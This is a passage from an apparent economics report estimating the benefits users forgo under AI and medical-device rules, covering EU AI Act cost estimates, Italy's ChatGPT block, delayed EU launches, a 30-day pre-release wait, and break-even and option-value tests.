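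The Center's other prominent figure is a cost of up to 400,000 euros for a small firm with one high-risk product. CEPS suspects that the Center added the highest set-up cost for a quality management system (330,000 euros) to one year of maintenance (71,400 euros). According to Mueller, 400,000 euros would take about 40% of the profits of a firm with a turnover of 10 million, which implies annual profits of about 1 million. If the firm spread the set-up cost over five years, it would pay about 137,000 euros a year including maintenance, or 14% of its profits. A firm that already had such a system, as MDR-certified device makers do, would pay much less.

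The Center also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%, which is more than the 17% compliance cost alone would cause. If firms kept their AI budgets fixed and compliance added 17% to the cost of every project, they could afford 14.5% fewer projects. If only a tenth of projects carried the extra cost, the fall would be about 1.5%. For a larger fall, firms would have to abandon projects they could still afford, and the Center had not observed firms doing so.

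Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, still cite the 17% and the 400,000 euros as upper limits for the systems that the Act affects. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, uses the 31 billion in its headline and puts the initial cost for a 50-person firm at 320,000 to 600,000 euros, with later costs of up to 150,000 a year. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Making digital regulation work*, puts the expected cost of meeting technical standards at about 200,000 euros a year for small and medium-sized firms, nearly three times CEPS's figure for maintaining a quality system.

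These are all forecasts, since no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties. The Center's five-year forecast period ended in 2025, and companies did not incur the costs it predicted for those years. Both 2021 estimates also predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so neither covers the cost of regulating frontier models.

Compliance cost is also not the same as forgone benefit. A firm that withdraws a product instead of complying spends nothing on compliance, but its customers lose the product. Suppose that 100 products would each cost 137,000 euros a year to keep compliant. If all 100 stay on the market, the total is 13.7 million euros. If ten leave, compliance spending falls to 12.3 million, although the rule has done more damage. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) acknowledges that its estimate leaves out deterred investment,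 slower adoption of digital technology and the departure of entrepreneurs, which are the ways the Act could cause forgone benefits.

### Two sudden withdrawals

Italy is the only well-studied case in which a regulator's order took a popular AI product away from existing users. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over its use of personal data and its lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

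The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the effect of Italy's block on ChatGPT in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. In a difference-in-differences comparison, Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Data on Google searches and use of the Tor network suggested that it recovered because Italians had turned to tools for getting around the block.

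If output returned to normal on the third day, the loss was about one day's work per programmer, or roughly 6% of the working days during the ban. That figure is fragile because the direction of the effect depends on the programmer's experience. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) extended the study to more than 36,000 users and added measures of quality. It found that less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code in the short term after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

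The setting favours a small estimate because the order did not cover rival tools such as GitHub's Copilot, the block was easy to evade, and ChatGPT was four months old. Programmers in 2026 hand over whole tasks to AI agents, so losing those agents would probably disrupt more work. The study measures activity on GitHub, and nobody has measured what Italian students, translators or people who used ChatGPT to understand a medical letter lost because of the ban. A lasting withdrawal could have different effects, since existing users would have time to find alternatives but new users would never start.

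The second case involves more capable models. According to the Lawfare analysis of American licensing, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what users lost in that time.

The order was sudden, so customers had no time to prepare in ways that would have distorted the "before" period. A comparison group is harder to find than when Italy lost ChatGPT and its neighbours kept it, because an order against a model's developer can affect customers in many countries at once. Researchers could instead compare firms that had relied on the two models with similar firms that used other suppliers. Most customers could switch to an older Anthropic model or a competitor's, so the forgone benefit is the difference in quality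 between the withdrawn models and the next best, plus the cost of switching. AI companies and their customers hold most of the records of who switched and how their work changed.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have held back several prominent AI products from the EU. Tomić and Dragičević mention complaints from Elon Musk, Meta and Apple, and note that such individual cases are the main basis for the belief that EU rules suppress innovation. The table lists four cases.

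| Product | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Gap | Law in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Meta's licence still excluded EU developers in April 2025 | At least 7 months | GDPR |

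The four disputes were mainly about data protection and competition law, not the AI Act. The data protection cases concerned what companies told users about their data and whether they could train models on Europeans' posts. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals, which Apple argued could force it to weaken its users' privacy and security. Counting Apple's delay as a cost of AI safety rules would therefore be a mistake.

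Europeans also lost less than these gaps suggest. Apple released its features on European iPhones in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Without the Digital Markets Act, Europeans could have had an English version five months earlier, but many would have had little use for it. Mac owners in the EU could use that version from October 2024. Google released Bard in Brazil on the same day as in the EU, so European law may not explain the whole four-month delay. Throughout these delays, Europeans could use other chatbots, including ChatGPT.

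The gap understates the loss for Meta AI in one respect, because the version that arrived in Europe in March 2025 could at first only chat in text, while the American version could also generate images. Meta had also not trained it on European users' data, which may have made it less useful to them but protected the people whose posts Meta left out.

Companies have reasons to blame a rule for a delay. A feature may be unfinished or unprofitable in a given country, and AI companies also postpone models because of their own safety tests. A company in a dispute with a regulator gains if its customers blame the regulator for a missing product. The data protection cases are better supported, because the Irish regulator confirmed that it had raised concerns with both Google and Meta. Its intervention is evidence that a law played a part, but it shows little about how soon the company would otherwise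 have launched.

The opposite problem is that companies announce only some of the products they hold back. Start-ups, for example, rarely announce that they have skipped a country. In November 2025, a panel of experts warned that the AI Act could keep some medical device developers out of Europe (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Experts look for relief from EU AI Act for medtech industry*). Nobody has counted these developers, and their decisions would be as hard to trace as those of the device makers that never applied under the MDR.

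Delays should be easier to count fully for AI than for devices, because companies publish release dates and lists of supported countries. A researcher could record every consumer release by the main AI companies over several years and compare when each one reached the EU and similar markets. The four cases above cannot show whether late arrival is usual or rare, because they leave out releases that reached Europe on time.

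Governments outside Europe can also cause delays. According to the Lawfare analysis, OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model in 2026 at the US government's request. No one has published an estimate of that restriction's effect either.

For medical AI, forecasts of potential benefits take the place of evidence on delays. The review *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* cites a MedTech Europe estimate that AI could save about 400,000 lives and 200 billion euros a year in the EU. By comparison, Gandjour estimated that 20 years of progress in all medical devices avoids 19,000 deaths a year in Germany, or about 100,000 when scaled to the EU's population. The AI forecast is four times that. Even if the forecast is right, it describes AI that health systems have fully adopted. Hospitals would take years to adopt the products even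 without a regulatory delay, so dividing the 400,000 by 12 would not give the deaths caused by a month's delay.

### Products with fewer functions

Rules can also change what a product does without affecting its release date. Many AI systems could improve after launch by learning from new patients or adjusting to new equipment. Freyer and colleagues explain that such an update may count as a significant change that requires a new assessment, which often leads manufacturers to sell a version that never changes. The device's accuracy may then decline as hospitals and patients change. The AI Act lets a provider have certain future changes approved in advance, and the proposed MDR reform would do the same, but this helps only with changes the manufacturer can predict.

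Nobody has estimated how many diagnoses these frozen models miss. A study would have to compare a frozen model with an updated version on the same recent patients. The problem could spread beyond medicine after 2027, because the exemption for high-risk systems already on sale lasts only as long as their design stays essentially the same.

Firms may also redesign a product so that it escapes the Act. Yew and colleagues describe several ways to do this while technically complying with the law. A provider could, for example, place a person between the software and the final decision and argue that the system is too dependent on people to count as AI. The researchers present these strategies as hypotheses and support them mostly with examples from other fields. For instance, after the EU regulated genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar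 plants that the rules did not cover.

If companies avoided the Act's high-risk rules, users would keep most of the product, so the forgone benefits would be smaller, but so would the safety gains. Withdrawals would also be harder to count, because a company might withdraw its high-risk system and sell nearly the same software under another description.

### Device approvals, patents and funding

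One study has looked for effects of the AI Act on medical AI before the high-risk duties apply. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, examined six years of AI device approvals, patent filings and venture capital for AI health start-ups, comparing the periods before and after the EU announced the Act. Their sources included the FDA, the OECD, the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database and the Health AI Register, which lists AI products for medical imaging.

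Graham and Nur Akcan found no sustained, statistically significant change after the announcement. They conclude that it did not significantly change the number of approved devices in the EU, contrary to what earlier research had suggested. The OECD data showed different averages for EU and non-EU countries, but this comparison was only descriptive, and the averages may have differed before the announcement too.

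The result makes a sudden collapse in medical AI unlikely, but the study had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, five weeks before the MDR began to apply and raised the cost of certifying software, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effects of the two laws. A fall in approvals might have been due to the MDR, and if approvals did not fall, fast growth in medical AI could have offset losses from both laws.

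There may also be too few approvals to detect a decline. Suppose, for illustration, that European regulators and notified bodies approved 40 AI devices a year before the announcement, or 120 over three years. If yearly counts vary only by chance, a comparison with the next three years would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about a third, but would usually miss a drop of a fifth. Growth in the number of AI devices would make a decline even harder to detect, because researchers would first have to estimate how many approvals to expect without the Act.

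Approvals also respond late. A device that reached the market in 2022 or 2023 had usually been in development before the proposal was announced, and its maker did not yet have to meet the new requirements. The proposal could also have brought launches forward, if firms wanted to start selling before the rules took effect. FDA approvals are useful for comparison, but they record what reached American patients. The device evidence showed that patents reflect plans for the world market more than for Europe.

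The investment boom and slump that obscure the MDR's effect on funding also obscure the AI Act's effect. A few very large deals can dominate a single sector's total, so a 10% loss of funding would be hard to see in the yearly figures.

Tomić and Dragičević's test of AI patents in general, which stops in 2021, has similar weaknesses. In 2021, patents for core AI techniques were 98% above their 2016–20 average in the EU and 79% above it in the United States. In their synthetic control test, AI's share of patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the EU than in the weighted mix of other countries. That difference ranked seventh among 12 (p = 0.58), so it could easily be due to chance.

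Tomić and Dragičević also tested the claim that EU rules drive AI researchers to America, a cost that the Center for Data Innovation said its total left out. Between 2018 and 2022, patents invented in the United States for EU applicants outnumbered patents invented in the EU for US applicants by 22 to 47 a year. They read this as a net flow of American talent to Europe. But the data record where inventors live and who applies for the patent, not whether inventors have moved, so the test would miss emigration. A researcher who leaves Paris for California is recorded only as an inventor living in the United States. The data would also count an engineer in California who works for a German company as a gain for the EU, even if that engineer never moved.

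## Estimating the forgone benefits of one AI rule

Because so few cases have been observed, the benefits users forgo under an AI safety rule have to be estimated by calculation. A 30-day wait before release is a convenient rule to try because it is simple and close to the voluntary arrangement in the June 2026 executive order. That order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer releases it to "other trusted partners". For simplicity, the estimate assumes that the wait is compulsory and covers every frontier model.

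For a missing device, the forgone benefit was the number of users times the benefit per user, less whatever alternatives replace. For a late AI model, the same idea becomes:

forgone benefit per release = annual consumer surplus from AI × share added by the new model × days of delay ÷ 365

Consumer surplus, the value to users beyond what they pay, combines the number of users and the benefit to each. The share of surplus that a new model adds replaces the substitution rate in this calculation, because older models stay on sale and still provide most of the benefit. If consumer surplus from AI is $100 billion a year and a new model adds 10%, a 30-day wait costs consumers 100 × 0.10 × 30 ÷ 365, or about $0.8 billion per release. These inputs are round numbers for illustration, and better estimates exist for some of them.

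### How much later the model would arrive

The true delay runs from the date the company would have released the model without the rule, so it can be shorter or longer than 30 days. The law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). A company that already spends three weeks testing a finished model could let the government in on the first day. The rule would then add nine days, and the forgone benefit would fall from $0.8 billion to about $0.25 billion. If the company's own tests last longer than 30 days, the rule adds no delay.

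The delay could also exceed 30 days, because the order's access period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the public may get it later. If the company gives partners two weeks of exclusive access that it would not otherwise have given them, the public waits 44 days. A May draft of the order allowed an access period of up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

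Certification times are also a poor guide to how long patients wait for a device, but the records for AI are better. A developer knows when a model finished training and when its own tests ended, and a researcher with those dates could calculate the added delay for each release. But the developer's intended release date is private and can change when a rival launches something or a test goes badly. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models are covered, so outsiders may not even know which releases were delayed.

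### What AI is worth to its users

The newest published estimate of US consumer surplus from generative AI is $183 billion a year for July 2026, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The lab's figure for July 2025 was $116 billion.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked a sample of American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user, which was $124.50 a month in March 2026. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year.

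Half of the users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. The average, $124.50, is 11 times as high because a minority value AI very highly. About 12% refused even $500. If each of them is counted at exactly $500, they contribute $60 of the average, or nearly half of the measured surplus. Their true valuations are unknown. If they averaged $1,000 a month, the total for July 2026 would be about $270 billion instead of $183 billion.

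Other features of the survey could make the total too high. The offers were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may be keener on AI than the average user. Card payments give some support to that worry. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined the transactions of 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for one of four major AI services in April 2026. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a quarter of AI users had a paid subscription, which would be about one adult in seven. Employers' accounts and services outside the four could explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

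An older figure of $97 billion for 2024 is still in circulation. Slides by Collis, one of the economists behind the survey, show that it comes from 82.3 million users at $98 a month. The July 2025 estimate also uses $98, and the demand curve on the slides has almost the same median as the survey's. The rise from $97 billion to $116 billion therefore probably reflects only a larger number of users.

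This step suits AI better than devices because people choose their own chatbots and can say what they would want in return for giving them up. However, the survey measures the loss of every AI tool at once, while a 30-day wait would only delay new models. The survey also covers only Americans, but a wait imposed on American developers would delay their models for users in most other countries too.

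Using $183 billion instead of the illustrative $100 billion gives a loss of about $1.5 billion per release. That is around $12 per user on average, and a little over $1 for the median user.

### What the new model adds

Nobody has measured how much of the consumer surplus depends on having the newest model. The 10% is an assumption, and most of the evidence suggests it is too high for a typical release.

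Egan and colleagues found that the leading services have become closer substitutes as their capabilities have converged. Consumers vary widely in how much they like AI but have much weaker preferences between providers. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's paying customers are still subscribed a year later, and switching rises around major releases. This switching means that some customers notice new models, and that a customer whose preferred company has to wait to release a model can move to another company's latest one.

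People who notice a better answer may still not pay more for it. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate the writing of four unnamed models and then bid for access to them. Participants could tell the models apart and had consistent preferences, but those who thought a model wrote better did not bid significantly more for it. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and good writing is only part of what a new model offers.

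The survey data allow a rough check on the 10% figure. Average value per user rose by 27% between July 2025 and March 2026, then slipped slightly by July 2026. Even if better models caused the whole rise, they added at most about 27% in a year, which is what two or three releases with a 10% gain would add. If three companies each released a major model every quarter, the average gain per release would be about 2%.

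That 2% is also consistent with each service's share of users. In March 2026, 19% of the people surveyed used Claude and 81% used ChatGPT, with many using both. The survey found no significant difference in how much users of different services valued AI. A release that made AI 10% more valuable to everyone who uses Claude would therefore raise the total by about 1.9%, and the same improvement to ChatGPT would raise it by about 8%.

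But the check can understate the gain from better models, because it counts anyone who already refuses $500 as $500 however much the models improve. These heavy users are the most likely to benefit from a more capable model. Programmers who hand whole tasks to AI agents may have gained far more than 27% without raising the average.

### Which input matters most

The table starts from the $1.5 billion estimate and changes one input at a time.

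| Input | Low value | Loss per release | High value | Loss per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual consumer surplus (base: $183 billion) | $97 billion, the 2024 figure | $0.8 billion | $270 billion, if the keenest users average $1,000 a month | $2.2 billion |
| Delay that the rule adds (base: 30 days) | 14 days | $0.7 billion | 90 days | $4.5 billion |
| Share added by the new model (base: 10%) | 2% | $0.3 billion | 27% | $4.1 billion |

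The surplus estimate has attracted the most research, but it changes the loss by a factor of less than three, compared with about six for the delay and more than 13 for the new model's share. The loss per release ranges from about $70 million when all three inputs are at their low values to $18 billion when all three are at their high values.

The government sets the length of the wait, and a company can eliminate its effect by running its own tests at the same time. The value of the newest model is therefore the most important unknown. Researchers could measure it by changing the survey question to how much users would want in return for going back to last quarter's models for a month.

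The number of releases in a year has little effect on the estimated annual loss. If a year's improvements raise AI's value to consumers by 27% and each arrives 30 days late, consumers lose roughly $4 billion, whether the gain comes from one large release or 12 small ones. This method can't be used for medical devices because nobody has surveyed how much their combined value rises each year.

### Benefits outside consumer surplus

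Almost half of the AI users surveyed use it at work. Their answers should include whatever makes their own jobs easier, but not the extra profit for their employers. So far that omission may be small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), found that AI's effects on economy-wide productivity still appeared small in mid-2026, and that most firms used it lightly or not at all.

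The forgone gain to business could become the largest part of the loss. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year. If AI raised it by 0.1%, the gain would be $30 billion a year, and a 30-day delay to a model that adds a tenth to that gain would cost about $0.25 billion. If AI raised output by more than about 0.6%, the gain to business would be larger than the consumer surplus.

A 30-day wait before release can also delay research, because outside scientists would start using a new model later and some of their results would arrive correspondingly later. The developer loses less because it can still use the model internally during the wait. Some of the formula's biggest possible errors come from rules that restrict internal use. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. It suggests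 that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for such work, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Such delays can compound. A company that has to use an older model to help build its next one finishes later, which in turn delays the project after it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were not longer because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. The group's own results are similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout, would postpone AI able to automate nearly all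 white-collar work by a median of about four weeks. This agreement is weak confirmation, since both results rely on the same group's modelling.

Some uses may never start. A teacher who would have built a course around a new model in September may not do it in October, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits. If 1% of the new model's benefit is lost for good in this way, and would otherwise have lasted three years, that adds about $0.5 billion to the $1.5 billion. The 1% is a guess, and we can't estimate it from the device evidence because cancelled launches leave so little trace. Most users who have to wait a month for a model can probably begin as soon as it appears.

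A rule may also bring gains to subtract from its forgone benefits. Developers use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. If a rule leaves some chips idle and the company uses them to serve customers, people get faster answers or higher usage limits during the delay.

### Delays that carry over and delays that fade

The yearly loss also depends on whether a delay to one model affects the next. Suppose a company plans four releases a year and the rule delays the first by 30 days. If researchers keep working on later models during each wait, each release is late only by its own 30 days, and the delays total 120 days. If work on each model cannot begin until the previous one is released, the delays grow to 30, 60, 90 and 120 days, a total of 300. If the company learns to run the government's tests during its own testing, only the first release is late, and the total is 30 days.

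A wait before release most resembles the 120-day case, because it blocks a finished product while research goes on. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes lags that restrict only the developer's internal use from "uniform" lags, which also restrict outside users. A uniform lag would cause both the immediate loss to consumers and the compounding delay to research.

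Anthropic's decision to slow down is an example of a delay that can largely fade. In November 2026 the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than a tenth of the six weeks, although the group thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

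The main reason is that other research continues while the pretraining run waits. Engineers keep finding better training methods, and the run benefits from all of them when it starts. The post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason not to make companies delay training itself.

If the benefits to users followed the same path, the forgone benefit of Anthropic's delay would be very small. For a model that adds 2% to consumer surplus, the formula gives about $0.4 billion for a six-week delay and $25 million for a delay of two and a half days. The $25 million figure is probably too low, because users cannot try a model until the company releases it, and that release could slip by weeks even if the field as a whole loses only days.

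It is also uncertain whether the six weeks were a real delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, and one reader asked in a comment whether Anthropic might have finished one pretraining run and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Amodei says the company chose the delay to meet a higher safety standard, and calls it very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Only the company's earlier training schedule could show whether the pause changed its plans. The same uncertainty applies to device makers' withdrawals, since many firms were already going to drop some of those products.

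Catch-up is easiest to see in the economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A single AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers for about 18 months, until its AI can outperform top human experts. Progress in the model responds weakly to computing power, so halving the share for capability research slows progress by about 29%. Customers lose because better models arrive later, and so does the computing power that research no longer needs once the company reaches its goal. Once the slower path also reaches the goal, customers get the same services as on the faster path, and the loss stops growing.

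The fixed end point is an assumption, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk. Users who are always 30 days behind lose something every year if AI keeps improving indefinitely, but they eventually lose almost nothing if progress levels off, because each new model is then hardly better than the last.

### How AI models differ from medical devices

Five differences affect how much of the device method carries over to a rule like this.

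| | Medical devices | Frontier AI models | Consequence for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of a product | Often decades | Often months | A wait can take up a large part of a model's useful life |
| Price | Changes slowly | Falls quickly | The first month on sale is usually worth less to users than later ones |
| Uses | One or a few | Thousands | The wait delays harmless uses along with risky ones |
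| Products already on sale | Makers had to certify them again | They stay on sale | There is no wave of withdrawals |
| Products outside the rule | Few, and hard for patients to reach | Foreign and open-weight models, available online | Users lose less |

Short product lives complicate the comparison. A catheter that hospitals use for 20 years loses 0.4% of its time on sale if it launches 30 days late. A model due to be replaced by a better one after six months loses a sixth of its time on sale if it launches 30 days late and its replacement arrives on schedule. If every model is delayed equally, none loses time on sale, but users get each new version 30 days later.

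The fourth difference probably matters most. The MDR can remove a device and its substitutes together, but when a 30-day wait begins, every chatbot user still has the previous model, even if the wait covers all AI companies. Users would lose the previous models only if companies retired them before releasing the new ones, and companies would have little reason to do that.

Foreign models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit the loss further. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. For most users, the best substitute during a 30-day wait would still be an American model from a few weeks earlier. During a year-long wait, Chinese models might overtake that American model, and the substitution rate would depend on how willing people and companies were to use the Chinese ones.

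### Barring a use instead of delaying a model

The device method is much better suited to a rule that bars a use entirely, which would cause a different kind of loss. If a government forbade chatbots to answer personal questions about health, the release of better models would not end the loss, because none of them could be used for that purpose. As with a withdrawn catheter, the forgone benefit each year would be the value of the use, minus whatever people still got from doctors, websites and friends.

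If health questions accounted for 5% of consumer surplus and the alternatives replaced half of that value, the ban would cost about $4.6 billion a year. That is close to the $4 billion a year from delaying every new model by 30 days, but the two costs would soon diverge. If AI stopped improving, the delay would cost nothing, but the ban would still cost $4.6 billion a year. If the value of using AI for health questions grew by 27% a year, the ban would cost about $39 billion over five years.

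Both the 5% and the half are invented, and existing surveys can't replace them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people what they use AI for, and 84% named looking for information, 55% practical guidance and 40% technical help. People who used AI for these purposes valued it more than people who did not, but this compares different users, so it doesn't give the value of any one use. A better survey would offer people money to stop asking chatbots about their health for a month while keeping all their other uses of AI.

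The substitution rate would also vary far more from person to person than it does for a wait. Someone with a family doctor nearby might lose very little, while someone who cannot afford an appointment might have no other source of advice. A few of those people would miss an early warning of a serious illness, and hardly any of them could put a price on that warning in a survey. Estimating that part of the loss would require comparing patients' health with and without the product, as it does for a medical device.

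## Weighing forgone benefits against harms avoided

Deciding whether a rule is worth having requires comparing its forgone benefits with the harm it prevents, and usually at least one of the two is unknown. Economists and lawyers have proposed several tests for deciding under these conditions, and the same rule can pass one and fail another.

### Balancing wrongful approvals and refusals

The most direct method is to add up the expected gains and losses of each option and choose the best total. Supporters of this method want regulators to count a wrongful refusal as a harm, just like a wrongful approval, and to weigh each by its probability and severity:

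expected harm = chance the product is useless × chance of approving it anyway × harm from a useless product + chance the product works × chance of refusing it × benefit lost

Drug regulators usually set the threshold for a trial so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. For a trial of a given size, a stricter threshold stops more useless drugs but also more useful ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that medicine took the conventional thresholds from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm.

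The final version of that study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), used American data on death and disability to calculate the best threshold for 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. Patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a useless drug but may lose their only chance if the regulator refuses a useful one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2–1.5%, so the usual one was too lenient.

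The same reasoning can be used to work out how much worse a wrongful approval must be than a wrongful refusal to justify an existing threshold. Suppose that half of all tested drugs work, and that a trial has the usual 2.5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of passing a drug that works. If we count only patients treated after the trial, that threshold minimises expected harm when a wrongful approval is about 4.8 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the two were equally bad, the best threshold would be about 8%.

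Patients can supply the weights themselves. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which heart failure patients chose between hypothetical devices with different risks and survival gains. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best significance threshold was 3.2%, close to the conventional 2.5%, and it could fall below 2.5% for patients who disliked risk. Device makers and the FDA funded the study, and some of their employees co-wrote it.

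Montazerhodjat and Lo also argue that a drug for 100,000 people needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000, because a wrong decision affects more people. By that logic, a catheter for a few hundred newborns should need much less evidence than a coronary stent. The MDR's risk classes do not depend on how many patients need a device.

Even with better data, the method would transfer poorly to AI, because an AI model can harm people who never used it. The patients harmed by a useless cancer drug are the same people who would have benefited from an effective one. A dying patient's willingness to take a risk is therefore a good reason to lower the approval standard for a drug, but a programmer's eagerness for a new model is a weaker reason to expose everyone else to danger.

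### Break-even analysis

When nobody knows the chance of a harm, a regulator can instead calculate how large a reduction in that chance would justify the rule. This is the break-even probability:

break-even probability = forgone benefit ÷ size of the harm

With round-number inputs, a 30-day wait before the release of a new AI model costs users about $0.8 billion. To break even against a harm of $1 trillion, the wait must lower the probability of that harm by 0.08 percentage points per release. If one release in 125 would otherwise cause such a harm, the wait breaks even by preventing one case in ten. If only one release in 1,250 would, it has to prevent every case.

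The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the loss and other sizes of harm. Its figures are percentage points per release.

| Loss to users per release | $100 billion harm | $1 trillion harm | $10 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million (all inputs low) | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| $0.8 billion (round numbers) | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| $1.5 billion (survey estimate of consumer surplus) | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
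| $18 billion (all inputs high) | 18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The waits cost users roughly $4 billion a year, however many releases there are. To offset that cost, the waits would together have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.4 percentage points.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, the $0.8 billion harm equals 80 lives. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, a loss of $13 trillion at the same rate. Waiting would therefore break even if it cut the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic on that scale by one in 16,000.

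Break-even analysis can sometimes show whether a rule does more harm than good without an estimate of how well the rule works. If faulty devices kill only 300 people a year in Germany, the low end of Gandjour's range, the MDR would cause more deaths than it prevents even if it prevented all 300, because device withdrawals cause 535 deaths in the published model. We can't set a similar upper limit on the harm an AI rule could prevent, because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is without the rule.

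The calculation also does not show whether the rule achieves the reduction. The required reduction is net, so any danger the rule creates must be subtracted from the danger it removes. For example, a model that helps criminals find software flaws may also help defenders repair them, and delaying the model delays both.

Break-even analysis cannot separate good rules from bad ones when the harm is human extinction. Valuing about 340 million Americans at $10 million each puts the loss at $3.4 quadrillion in the United States alone, so a 30-day wait would break even if it reduced the probability of extinction by about one in four million. No test could detect a reduction that small. Almost any rule would pass, even one that made extinction slightly more likely, as long as its supporters believed it made extinction less likely.

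### When waiting pays

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden disadvantage if better information is on its way. Arrow and Fisher's example was building on a natural area, after which nobody can act on a later discovery that it was worth preserving. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open option value.

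Suppose a new technology provides 100 in benefits if it is safe and does 300 in harm if it is not, and there is a 20% chance it is harmful. Releasing it now is worth 80 − 60 = 20 on average. Now suppose that waiting reduces the benefits by a tenth but reveals whether the technology is harmful. The developer then releases it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average, which is 52 more than releasing it now.

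If the wait reveals nothing, its value is 72 − 54 = 18, slightly less than the value of releasing at once. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if it catches at least one harmful technology in 27. But the 72 also depends on somebody being able to stop the release. Under the voluntary American arrangement, what officials learn has value only if the company agrees to act on it or the government uses another power, such as export controls.

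Waiting can also reveal nothing about a harm that appears only when people use the product. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this case over two periods. In the model, the more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely any harm is to appear before the second.

Suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If people learn nothing from the first period, adopting AI is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below 33%. If they can abandon it after seeing the damage, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 49%, because the first period shows whether AI is harmful. If they cannot abandon it, immediate full adoption is best only below about 21%. At a chance of 30%, it is best to start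 with about 60% of possible uses.

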